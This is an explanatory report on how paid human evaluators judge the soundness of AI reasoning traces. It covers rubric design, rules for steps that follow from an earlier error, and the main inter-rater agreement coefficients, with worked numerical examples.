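# Agreement and Calibration Among Paid Human Evaluators of AI Reasoning

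## What paid evaluators judge and why their agreement is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually write out their reasoning before answering a hard question. This reasoning trace may be a few lines of algebra, an argument in prose or a complete proof. Companies that build these models and researchers who test them pay people to judge whether the reasoning is sound. Researchers call these people raters, annotators, labelers, judges or graders; this report uses "evaluator" for all of them. Evaluators follow a rubric, the written rules that define each label or score. A label may be as simple as "sound" or "flawed".

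Two evaluators who read the same trace sometimes label it differently, and usually there is no answer key to show which of them is right. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that if there were one, nobody would need the labels. Project managers therefore measure how often evaluators agree as a substitute for accuracy.

### Why the final answer is not enough

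The easy way to check a model is to compare its final answer with the known one. A computer can do this instantly, and developers have trained models by rewarding every match. But a right answer can rest on bad steps. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both 6s, which leaves the correct answer, 1/4. In another of its examples, a solver finds x = −5 when the true value is 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value, so the error doesn't change the final answer.

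Mang and colleagues collected correct answers with unsound reasoning from a small model whose training had rewarded only final answers, and sorted them into six kinds. In the kind they call miracle steps, the correct expression suddenly appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it. To find out where the expression came from, they made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct one for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% of problems with the other kinds of flaw, which suggests that the model had often memorised the answer. Stronger models also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. On a set of 32 questions, this was true of 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers had picked these questions because they tended to lead the small model to correct answers through unsound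 reasoning, so the rates don't carry over to ordinary questions.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides a less selective test, with human verdicts on over 5,000 model-written proofs. On problems from an existing final-answer benchmark, two leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, reached the right answer about equally often. When judges also required a valid proof, Gemini lost about 8% of its accuracy, while only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Checking the proof probably matters most on hard problems, since *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found flawed steps behind right answers more often as problems got harder. Readers also can't rely on a model to admit failure. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus, the model admitted that it could not solve the problem in just 114.

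A computer can check some reasoning without a human reader, by running code or verifying a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But most reasoning traces are in ordinary prose, and outside mathematics there is often no answer key. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the example of a financial analysis, which has no objective test of quality. AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work in their field looks like.

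### What the judgements are for, and who makes them

Human judgements of reasoning have three main uses: training reward models, building benchmarks and validating automated graders.

A reward model is a program that scores another model's output during training, so that the other model learns to produce output that scores well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built one for proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They gathered 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. They then trained a verifier to predict those scores and used it as the reward model for a proof-writing system. The verifier could predict the right score for a flawed proof while citing errors that did not exist, so mathematicians scored its critiques as well. In the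 last two rounds of training, an automated pipeline did all the labelling, and checks found its labels in line with expert judgement. This saves much human reading but makes the remaining human judgements more important. If the first mathematicians all tended to accept a certain kind of gap, the verifier could learn to accept it too and carry that error into every later round.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with settled labels. Zheng and colleagues' ProcessBench has 3,400 worked solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step or declared every step correct, and a model under test must match their labels. When an expert's label is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses marks.

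Automated graders are usually language models instructed to mark other models' work. They are much cheaper than people, but a developer who wants to rely on one needs to know whether it marks as an expert would. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared seven automated graders with human experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. Several were too generous. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Without the experts' scores, a high pass rate would have suggested that the proofs were good.

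These evaluators range from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to contracted specialists. Evaluating proofs requires specialists. The ProcessBench experts knew mathematics at a doctoral level, but they still hesitated so much over competition problems that the team gave them reference solutions. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 judges who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. The 48 evaluators in QEDBench had at least taken doctoral coursework, and they worked more than 1,000 hours in total.

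Mercor, a company whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. One writer in the 凤凰网 story got an offer on a Sunday evening, had an induction call 45 minutes after signing, and then rated chatbot conversations until she had to sleep. Such conditions can affect how well evaluators agree. Fatigue causes mistakes, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may inflate agreement for the wrong reasons.

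### What agreement can and cannot tell

Reliability is how consistent the scores would be with other evaluators or on another day. Validity is how well the scores measure what the project set out to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Suppose two evaluators read the same 100 traces, and each marks 90 as sound and 10 as flawed. They both say "sound" on 83 traces and "flawed" on 3, so their percent agreement, the share of items with matching labels, is 86%. Two people who each labeled 10 traces "flawed" at random, without reading any, would agree on about 82, mostly because both would label most traces "sound". A chance-corrected coefficient divides the evaluators' improvement over chance, 4 traces, by the largest improvement possible, 18 traces, which gives about 0.22. Several such coefficients exist, and they differ mainly in how they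 calculate the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose a mathematician checks the 83 traces that both evaluators called sound and finds a subtle error in 6 of them. Percent agreement still counts all 6 as agreements, and so does every chance-corrected coefficient, because the correction only accounts for agreement expected by luck. The evaluators' labels do establish a minimum number of errors. If each trace has one correct label, every disagreement contains one wrong label, which makes 14 here. The 6 shared oversights add 12 more wrong labels, which comparing the two evaluators could not have revealed. Low agreement is therefore evidence against the labels' validity, but high agreement does not rule out errors that both evaluators made.

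Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams, most of them also as managers. Several interviewees said that high agreement does not imply correct labels. Most managers still calculated agreement and tried to raise it, because they felt outsiders would not accept their data otherwise.

A more direct check uses a gold-standard set, which consists of traces whose labels the project treats as correct, typically because experts have settled them. A manager can mix these traces into the ordinary workload and see how often each evaluator's labels match the gold ones. The check depends on the accuracy of the gold labels, and some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees added that a set which doesn't represent the real material will miss the same problems every time.

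Calibration means getting evaluators to apply the rubric in the same way, usually by having them score the same practice items and discuss their scores. (In forecasting, it means how closely stated probabilities match outcomes.) If most of the 14 disputed traces skip a routine step, and one evaluator counts that as a flaw while the other doesn't, a short session can settle which reading of the rubric to use. Agreement should then rise whichever reading they adopt, but validity improves only if that reading is right.

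### Three causes of disagreement

The evaluators in the example might disagree because one of them made a mistake, perhaps by skimming the trace, getting tired or missing a sign error. The rubric might also be unclear about whether a skipped step counts as a flaw. Or competent people might disagree about the trace even with a clear rubric, for example because the trace's notation can be read two ways or because the verdict depends on how much detail a reader can fairly expect.

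Each cause of disagreement needs a different remedy. Feedback, retraining or a second reader will catch mistakes, and a manager may have to drop an evaluator who keeps making them. If the rubric is unclear, someone has to rewrite it. If evaluators can reasonably disagree about a trace, the team can repair or discard it, or collect more judgements and record how much they vary. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five causes. They split the disputed items into those that contain too little information and those that depend on the evaluator's values or assumptions, and they add cases where the wrong sort of evaluator did the work, such as an AI system standing in for a person whose preferences the project wanted.

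Choosing the wrong remedy can also cost workers their pay. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated all low-agreement labels as errors, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and did not pay them. Such widespread disagreement was more likely due to problems with the instructions or the items. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018), a set of quality measures for crowd work, weights each worker's score by the quality of the items they handled, so that workers given unclear items do not look careless.

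The main cause of disagreement seems to depend heavily on the task. In the Open Proof Corpus, a single coordinator reviewed the disagreements and sorted them into misunderstandings, ambiguous instructions and errors that one judge had overlooked. Most were overlooked errors, which clearer instructions could not have prevented, though an earlier pilot had already cleared up some of the ambiguities. By contrast, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets recording which chatbot answers people prefer. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those. Judging whether an argument about policy or a business plan is well reasoned may be closer to choosing between chatbot answers than to judging a proof.

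Estimates of how much disagreement comes from annotator error deserve some caution, because assigning a cause is itself a judgement. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) sorted disputes over labels for names in text by cause, and attributed 10.5% to annotator error in English, 41.5% in Danish and 67.2% in Bavarian samples. Two assessors who independently sorted 50 of the English cases reached a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.62. They found it hardest to tell whether the text lacked context or the annotator lacked knowledge. Someone reviewing a disputed proof has a similar problem when one evaluator says a step does not follow and another finds it obvious.

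The causes of disagreement are easier to identify when evaluators give more than a label. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another, wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, and in a second round judged whether the reasons were valid. A label with no valid reason is probably a mistake, but when conflicting labels each have a valid reason, the annotators have read the item differently. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a method in which each rater gives a range of acceptable scores. Wide ranges suggest that the item is ambiguous, while narrow ranges that are far apart suggest that the raters disagree.

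Researchers also disagree about how far to push for agreement. Harvey and colleagues list better instructions among the remedies for subjectivity, whereas *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that genuine variation cannot and should not be eliminated. For reasoning traces, the right approach depends largely on the purpose of the evaluation. A rubric can set how much detail a proof must show, and that may be enough for a training signal. But if the aim is to learn what experts find convincing, the same rule hides their own views on how much detail is needed.

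### From rubric to final label

A team first writes the rubric and decides whether one item is a whole proof or a single step. It then recruits evaluators, tests them and trains them on practice traces. A pilot usually shows where the rubric fails. In the pilot for the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, and roughly 35% of those proofs had a second judge. The project's team then revised the instructions. Over the whole project, about 10% of proofs had a second judge.

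In the main round, evaluators label items without seeing one another's verdicts. The team computes agreement from these labels, before any discussion or correction, because matching labels after a discussion no longer show that two people reached the same verdict separately. Careful studies therefore report this figure, called pre-adjudication agreement. The team also compares the labels with the gold-standard set. If the results are poor, it looks for the cause and revisits the rubric, the evaluators or the items accordingly.

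The last step is to decide what to do with several labels for the same item. A panel of three or more evaluators can settle the item by majority vote. Another option is adjudication, where an additional person, usually with more expertise, decides the disputed cases. In QEDBench, two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third resolved their disagreements. A team can also keep every label and publish the spread. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees believed their items were genuinely ambiguous but still gave each one a single label, because the next stage of their project could use only one.

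## How the scoring task is defined

An unclear rubric can make careful evaluators disagree, so measured agreement depends partly on choices made before scoring begins. Whoever writes the rubric decides how much reasoning each label covers, how to treat steps that rely on an earlier mistake, how many levels the scale has, whether evaluators see a reference solution, and whether they may answer "uncertain".

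### Whole trace, every step or first error

An evaluator can give one verdict on a whole trace, label every step, or name only the first wrong step. In *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark built on school mathematics, annotators judged the whole solution and, if it was flawed, named the first wrong step and explained the error. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) labels every step, because a model's solution often contains several errors of different kinds and a first-error label records only one. Its benchmark has 50,118 step labels on 2,400 solutions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology.

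Step labels are comparable only if all annotators divide the trace in the same places. Ai and colleagues used a language model to split the solutions into steps before any annotator saw them. When the model altered a solution's content, they split that solution by hand.

Evaluators tend to agree less as the scoring question gets more specific. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which six annotators independently scored 18 solutions to very hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match. A project that published only the 86% figure would look far more reliable than one that published only the 43% figure,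 even if the same people had read the same traces.

### Steps that follow from a mistake

Suppose a model has to solve 2x + 5 = 11 and then work out x² + 4x. In step 3 it writes x = 2, where x = 3 is right. Steps 4 to 6 follow validly from x = 2, and the trace ends with 12 instead of 21. The labels depend on the marking rule:

| Step | What the trace contains | First-error rule | Strict rule | Error carried forward |
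|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x + 5 = 11 | correct (implied) | correct | correct |
| 2 | 2x = 6 | correct (implied) | correct | correct |
| 3 | x = 2 | first error | incorrect | incorrect |
| 4 | x² = 4 | no label | incorrect | correct |
| 5 | 4x = 8 | no label | incorrect | correct |
| 6 | x² + 4x = 12 | no label | incorrect | correct |

Under a first-error rule, which ProcessBench uses, the evaluator records the number of the first incorrect step and stops. Under a strict rule, the evaluator also marks every step that depends on the mistake as incorrect. Under an error-carried-forward rule, familiar from school exams, the evaluator marks the mistake as incorrect but accepts later steps that build on it soundly.

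Now suppose the rubric's only instruction is to mark each step correct or incorrect. One careful evaluator assumes the strict rule and another assumes that errors carry forward. Both read the trace correctly and find the mistake in step 3, but they disagree on steps 4, 5 and 6. Their percent agreement is therefore 50%, and their chance-corrected agreement is about 0.18. If the project had asked only for the first wrong step, or for a verdict on the whole trace, they would have agreed completely. The disagreement comes from the rubric rather than from their algebra, so one sentence specifying which rule to use would remove it.

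*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of solutions to olympiad problems, uses the strict rule because a competition proof earns full marks only if all of it is right. In an example from its instructions, step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8. Both steps count as incorrect, although the addition in step 2 is right.

This choice affects a large share of the labels. Annotators marked 780 of the benchmark's 1,860 steps incorrect, but the 200 solutions can contain at most 200 first errors. At least 580 of the incorrect labels, almost a third of all labels, must therefore be on steps after the first error. Some of those steps contain new mistakes, and the rest would count as correct if errors carried forward. The choice matters little for checking whether a proof holds, but a team measuring how often a model reasons badly would count the single slip in the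 example four times.

Other projects have chosen rules in between. *Beyond the First Error* (2025), which covers long traces in which a model revisits its own work, counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an error, but correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step after an error as incorrect if it uses that error to advance the argument, for instance to rule out an answer choice, but correct if it merely restates the current position.

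*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a separate label, "accumulation error", for a step that is valid in itself but rests on a wrong premise. Steps 4 to 6 in the example would all get this label. This is probably the most flexible option, since a team can later count accumulation errors as incorrect to get strict labels, or as correct to get the school-exam version. It takes more work, because someone has to identify which earlier steps each step depends on.

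### How Hard2Verify got its labels

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and collected solutions from three leading models of the time. They discarded unsuitable solutions and kept 200, with 1,860 steps in total. A company called Turing supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

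The researchers first ran a pilot in several rounds. They labelled three solutions themselves, went through samples with the annotators, asked for feedback and revised the instructions. They then sent out the solutions in batches and spot-checked the labels as they came in. Each solution went through initial labelling and three rounds of review. Annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and 63 minutes to review one, and the whole effort took over 500 hours.

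Pandit and colleagues report no agreement coefficient. Disagreements were resolved during review, so the final labels don't show where the rules were hard to apply.

The researchers then tested how well language models could reproduce the labels, and the results also varied with the unit being labelled. They used balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones. GPT-5 scored 89.7% on whole solutions and 86.5% on single steps, but 70.6% when asked directly for the first error. Its first-error score rose to 76.7% when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it had marked incorrect. Several weaker models did not improve with this method. Labelling each step may make a capable reader look more closely, though people might not respond as GPT-5 did.

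### What counts as an error

Even with a rule for dependent steps, evaluators need to know what makes a step wrong. A common problem is a claim that is true but poorly supported. In Hard2Verify, a step that claims "X follows from Y" is incorrect if the trace hasn't justified Y well enough. Yeadon and colleagues, however, tell annotators not to mark a plausible claim as an error merely because its justification is incomplete. Both rules suit their purpose, since one project grades proofs and the other looks for the first false statement. An evaluator who moved from one project to the other without new instructions would produce many disagreements.

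Omissions are awkward to mark because no written step contains the mistake. If a proof omits the case of negative numbers, one evaluator might mark the conclusion, another the step that divided the problem into cases, and a third nothing. Pandit and colleagues tell annotators to mark the last step when the overall proof misses a case. When the gap is in an intermediate result, annotators mark the step that states the result and every step that depends on it.

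Traces also contain false starts, where a model tries an approach, finds that it doesn't work and drops it. Some annotators will count this as an error, and in the physics pilot, exploratory reasoning was the largest single source of disagreement that came up in discussion. Yeadon and colleagues settled on a rule that abandoning an approach is not an error, but a false claim made during the attempt is.

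### Scales, reference solutions and "uncertain"

A binary label makes every evaluator choose a threshold, and a graded scale often only postpones that choice. Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NaturalProver*, an early study of proofs written by language models, had university mathematics students rate each proof from 0 to 5. A 3 meant that the proof had some gaps in its reasoning, and a 4 that it was correct or nearly correct. The researchers then counted a 4 or 5 as correct. Two students who differed by one point over how serious a gap was could therefore have their ratings counted as opposite verdicts.

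In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator picks the better of two traces and needs no threshold. But the label doesn't record whether either trace is sound. One trace wins even if both are flawed, and the choice may depend on style if both are sound. The high rate of disagreement in the chatbot preference data described earlier is a reason to be cautious about using this format to judge reasoning.

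Ai et al. and Pandit et al. both give evaluators reference solutions, which help with problems the evaluators couldn't easily solve themselves. The Hard2Verify instructions also state that the official solution may be only one of several valid approaches, which should stop annotators from penalising an unfamiliar one.

Evaluators can also rely on a reference answer instead of checking the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in the physics traces, with and without a reference answer described as correct. The answer raised average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. The models caught about 30 percentage points more of the errors in traces that reached a wrong answer, but showed no sign of improvement on traces that reached the right answer despite a faulty step. In a second test, the researchers gave seven of the models traces with wrong conclusions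 and presented each conclusion as the known correct answer. The models flagged 66 percentage points fewer of these traces than when they had the true answer. Human experts may be harder to mislead, but references do contain mistakes. Of the 99 questions the team examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

Projects also differ on whether evaluators may decline to decide. Hard2Verify's annotators had to mark each step correct or incorrect. Welleck and colleagues let evaluators answer "cannot determine", for example when a step makes valid progress but depends on an invalid earlier one. Steps 4 to 6 of the worked example could therefore receive yet another label.

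How a project treats "uncertain" answers can change the agreement figure a great deal. Suppose two evaluators agree on 86 of 100 traces. The first is then allowed to answer "uncertain" and does so on 10 of the 14 disputed traces and 5 of the others. If the project drops those 15 traces, the evaluators agree on 81 of the remaining 85, or 95%. If it treats "uncertain" as a third label, they agree on 81 of 100, or 81%. An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the project reports which method it used and how many traces it dropped.

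### Criteria about facts and criteria about preferences

Whether a step follows from the previous one doesn't depend on the reader, but how useful or clear it is partly does. In NaturalProver, students judged whether each step could be a helpful hint for proving the theorem on their own, so a strong student and a weak one could honestly give different answers.

The students' overall agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected coefficient for several evaluators) of 0.24. Agreement was relatively low on both correctness and usefulness. The students did better at identifying broad types of error, such as a faulty equation. Perhaps people know what to look for when asked about a specific type of error, but must each decide how much a small gap matters when asked "is this correct?"

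More recent studies outside mathematics find similar differences between criteria. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness, but 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity of structure and staying within scope. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) had two annotators score the written justifications for fact-checking verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, was 0.419 for correctness and −0.043 for coherence, which is slightly worse than chance.

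The coherence coefficient understates how closely the two annotators agreed. On a scale from 0 to 10, their scores differed by 0.46 points on average, and 92% of the pairs lay within one point of each other. The coefficient depends on variation between items, and almost everything scored about the same. Coherence scores have varied little elsewhere too. In *AVCORP* (2026), a study of reasoning in a game of hidden roles, both annotators passed all 200 traces on coherence. In the physics pilot, 92% of the coherence judgements had the same value.

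Today's models write fluently, so a coherence criterion probably distinguishes few of their reasoning traces, whether or not the evaluators share a standard. Yeadon and colleagues dropped their coherence criterion after the pilot, along with a field for the type of error, in which two categories accounted for about three quarters of the answers. That seems right for a project about soundness. A low agreement coefficient on clarity or usefulness matters less when the aim is to learn how readers differ.

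### How far better wording helps

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe MathArena, their platform for testing models on mathematics. They graded proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad with a jury of three language models, then reviewed every solution themselves. A language model had drafted the rubrics from reference solutions. Several drafts were so rigid that they excluded minor variations of valid approaches, and the team revised most of them by hand. Even so, small problems in the rubrics' phrasing often misled the automated judges and were a major source of disagreement between the human and automated grades.

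Dekoninck and colleagues compare the scores of three models in detail, and for these the jury's totals came within one percentage point of the human totals. But the two sets of grades weren't independent, because the human reviewers could read the jury's explanations, and on two geometry problems they looked mainly at issues the jury had already raised. Human evaluators might also cope better with clumsy wording, since they can guess what the author meant or ask.

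HealthBench, a 2025 dataset for evaluating medical chatbots, provides a larger test of how much the rubric matters. It contains physicians' judgements of whether a response meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the dataset's creators put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. The paper's own analysis covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and finds that they disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one response checked against one criterion.

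Physicians disagreed more on criteria that called for a value judgement than on criteria about facts or procedures, but the effect was small. The type of criterion, its length and the length of the response together accounted for only about 1% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The specific criterion they were applying explained between 3.6% and 6.9%. Removing the votes of seven unusually harsh or lenient physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement. Most of the disagreement was specific to the individual case, and none of the features that Borgohain and Mariathas tried predicted it well.

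The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or contained ambiguous phrasing, but no higher than usual when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Missing context still explained only about 3% of the variation, so fixing the conversations would not have removed most of the disagreement either.

A flawed problem can cause the same trouble for someone judging a reasoning trace. Yeadon and colleagues removed 11 of their 90 main questions during labelling because some were physically ill-posed and others had more than one defensible answer. One question about metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer used ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a trace that used it would have counted as wrong however good its reasoning was.

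## Agreement coefficients for category labels

A project can summarise how well its evaluators agree with any of several coefficients, and the choice can make the same labels look mediocre or good. Suppose evaluators A and B independently label 200 traces:

| | B: sound | B: flawed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound | 150 | 14 | 164 |
| A: flawed | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

They give the same label to 170 of the 200 traces, so their percent agreement is 0.85. Depending on how the project corrects for chance, it could also report 0.48, 0.70 or 0.79.

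### One formula, several estimates of chance

The common chance-corrected coefficients all have the same form:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 if the evaluators agree on everything, 0 if their agreement only matches the chance estimate, and negative if it is lower. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that nobody can observe chance agreement directly. Each coefficient therefore estimates it from an assumption about how people would label traces if they could not tell sound ones from flawed ones.

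Bennett's S, from 1954, assumes that a guesser uses every label equally often, so with q labels, two guessers would agree 1/q of the time. With two labels, chance agreement is 0.50, and an observed agreement of 0.85 gives S = (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. The two-label version is also called PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). It equals twice the percent agreement minus 1, so it contains the same information as percent agreement on a different scale.

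Scott's pi (1955) calculates chance agreement as if both raters guessed each label at its overall rate. Of A and B's 400 combined labels, 330 (82.5%) were "sound". Two people guessing at that rate would both say "sound" 0.825² of the time and both say "flawed" 0.175² of the time, for a total of 0.711. Pi is therefore (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) = 0.48.

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, calculates chance agreement from each evaluator's own label rates. A called 82% of the traces sound and B called 83% sound, so chance agreement is 0.82 × 0.83 + 0.18 × 0.17, again 0.711, and kappa is 0.48. Pi and kappa differ when one evaluator is stricter. If B had said "flawed" and A "sound" on all 30 disputed traces, A would have 20 flawed traces and B would have 50. Pi would stay at 0.48 because the overall balance of labels would not change, but kappa would rise to 0.50. Kappa can therefore go up when evaluators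 differ more in strictness, which is odd for a coefficient of agreement.

Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, extends Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, to three or more evaluators. For each trace, it takes the share of evaluator pairs that agree. If a panel of three splits two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so the share is 1/3. The average of these shares is the observed agreement, and the label frequencies pooled across all evaluators and traces give the estimate of chance agreement. Different people may label different traces, but every trace needs the same number of labels.

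Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For category labels, expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn without replacement from the whole pool differ. For the 400 labels here, this is 0.2895, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.2895 = 0.48. With two annotators, alpha is Scott's pi with a small-sample correction, which Menzner and Leidner derive; James incorrectly equates it with Cohen's kappa. Alpha can be calculated for any number of evaluators, even when some labels are missing. Like kappa, it has versions for graded scores that treat small differences as less serious than large ones.

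Gwet designed AC1 because he thought that pi and kappa overestimate chance agreement when one label dominates. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), he assumes that evaluators are certain about some items, and label those correctly, but guess on others. Agreement counts as chance only if at least one evaluator guessed, and a guess between two labels leads to agreement half the time. Since guesses can't be observed, Gwet approximates the frequency of guessing as 4 × the share of "sound" labels × the share of "flawed" labels. In the example, this is 4 × 0.825 × 0.175, or 0.578. Chance agreement is half of that, 0.289, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.289) / (1 − 0.289) = 0.79.

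Gwet reasons that when flaws are rare, an even split of labels suggests a lot of guessing. But if half the traces are in fact flawed, the labels can also split evenly, and the formula would then imply that at least one evaluator guessed on every trace, even if the evaluators agreed on nearly all of them.

| Measure | Assumption about chance | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | no correction | 0 | 0.85 |
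| Bennett's S (PABAK) | guessers use all labels equally | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| Scott's pi | guessers follow the pooled label rates | 0.711 | 0.48 |
| Cohen's kappa | guessers keep their own label rates | 0.711 | 0.48 |
| Fleiss' kappa | as for pi, with any number of evaluators | 0.711 | 0.48 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | as for pi, with a small-sample correction | 0.711 | 0.48 |
| Gwet's AC1 | evaluators guess on some traces only | 0.289 | 0.79 |

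S and AC1 also depend on how many labels the rubric offers. For more than two labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives AC1's chance agreement as the sum of share × (1 − share) over all labels, divided by one less than the number of labels. If the rubric had offered "uncertain" as a third option and neither evaluator had used it, S would rise to 0.78 and AC1 to 0.82, while kappa, pi and alpha would not change.

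### Agreement on the flawed traces, and margins of error

Specific agreement is calculated separately for each label, so it shows how often the evaluators agree about the flaws, which a single overall coefficient doesn't. A and B used the label "flawed" 70 times in total, and 40 of those labels were on the 20 traces that both called flawed. Their specific agreement on "flawed" is 40/70, or 0.57. For "sound" it is 300/330, or 0.91. When one evaluator called a trace flawed, the other did too only slightly more than half the time. For a project meant to find bad reasoning, specific agreement on "flawed" is probably the most important number.

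All of these figures would differ on another 200 traces. Percent agreement has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 0.025, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.90. If chance agreement is held at 0.711, the corresponding interval for kappa is 0.31 to 0.65. It is more than three times as wide because kappa's formula divides by 1 − 0.711, or 0.289. A similar rough calculation for specific agreement on "flawed" gives 0.42 to 0.70, which is also wide because only the 50 traces that at least one evaluator called flawed affect it.

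A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the labelled items, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient for each. In *AVCORP*, one human annotator and an automated judge agreed on 196 of 200 verdicts about whether the hypotheses in a trace were plausible. Kappa was 0.66, but its interval ran from 0.21 to 0.94 because so few traces had failed. For panels, the bootstrap also avoids the variance formula that many programs use for Fleiss' kappa, which Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* is not valid for constructing intervals.

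### Why kappa falls when flaws are rare

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described cases where two raters agree on almost everything but kappa is still low. This prevalence paradox occurs when nearly all items belong to one category. Each of the three sets below contains 200 traces and has a percent agreement of 0.85. The middle row is the original example.

| Both sound | Both flawed | Disputed | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Specific agreement on "flawed" |
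|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 85 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 150 | 20 | 30 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 168 | 2 | 30 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

As flaws get rarer, kappa falls sharply and AC1 rises. PABAK, which Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed in 1993, stays the same because it fixes chance agreement at 0.5.

A kappa of 0.04 is reasonable for the bottom row, even though the two evaluators agreed on 170 of the 200 traces. If their 30 disagreements divide evenly, each evaluator called 17 traces flawed, and only 2 of those were flagged by both. Two people who each picked 17 of the 200 traces at random would have 1.4 in common on average. The labels are therefore close to worthless as evidence that the evaluators can recognise the same flaws, and kappa is the only one of the three coefficients that reflects this.

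A better argument against kappa is that it can change even when evaluators' skill doesn't. Gwet shows that if evaluators are equally good at recognising sound and flawed items, and make their mistakes independently, percent agreement doesn't depend on how common flaws are, whereas kappa does. Suppose two such evaluators each judge 92% of traces correctly, whether the trace is sound or flawed. They will agree on about 85% of any set. If half the traces are flawed, their kappa is 0.71, but if 5% are flawed, it is 0.31. A manager who compared these two figures might conclude that the evaluators had become careless, when they had actually started judging a better model, whose traces contain fewer flaws.

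The lower figure still reflects a real problem. When 5% of traces are flawed, each evaluator correctly flags 4.6% of all traces and wrongly flags another 7.6%. Most of the "flawed" labels are therefore mistakes, whereas most would be correct if equally skilled evaluators judged a set in which half the traces were flawed. Kappa describes how well particular evaluators separated sound traces from flawed ones in a particular set, so it is a poor way to compare evaluators who worked on different sets.

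### When an evaluator uses only one label

If A calls every trace sound, percent agreement is the share of traces that B calls sound. Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is the same share, so kappa is 0 whether the evaluators agree on half the traces or on 99% of them. If B also calls every trace sound, chance agreement is 1, the formula divides zero by zero, and kappa is undefined.

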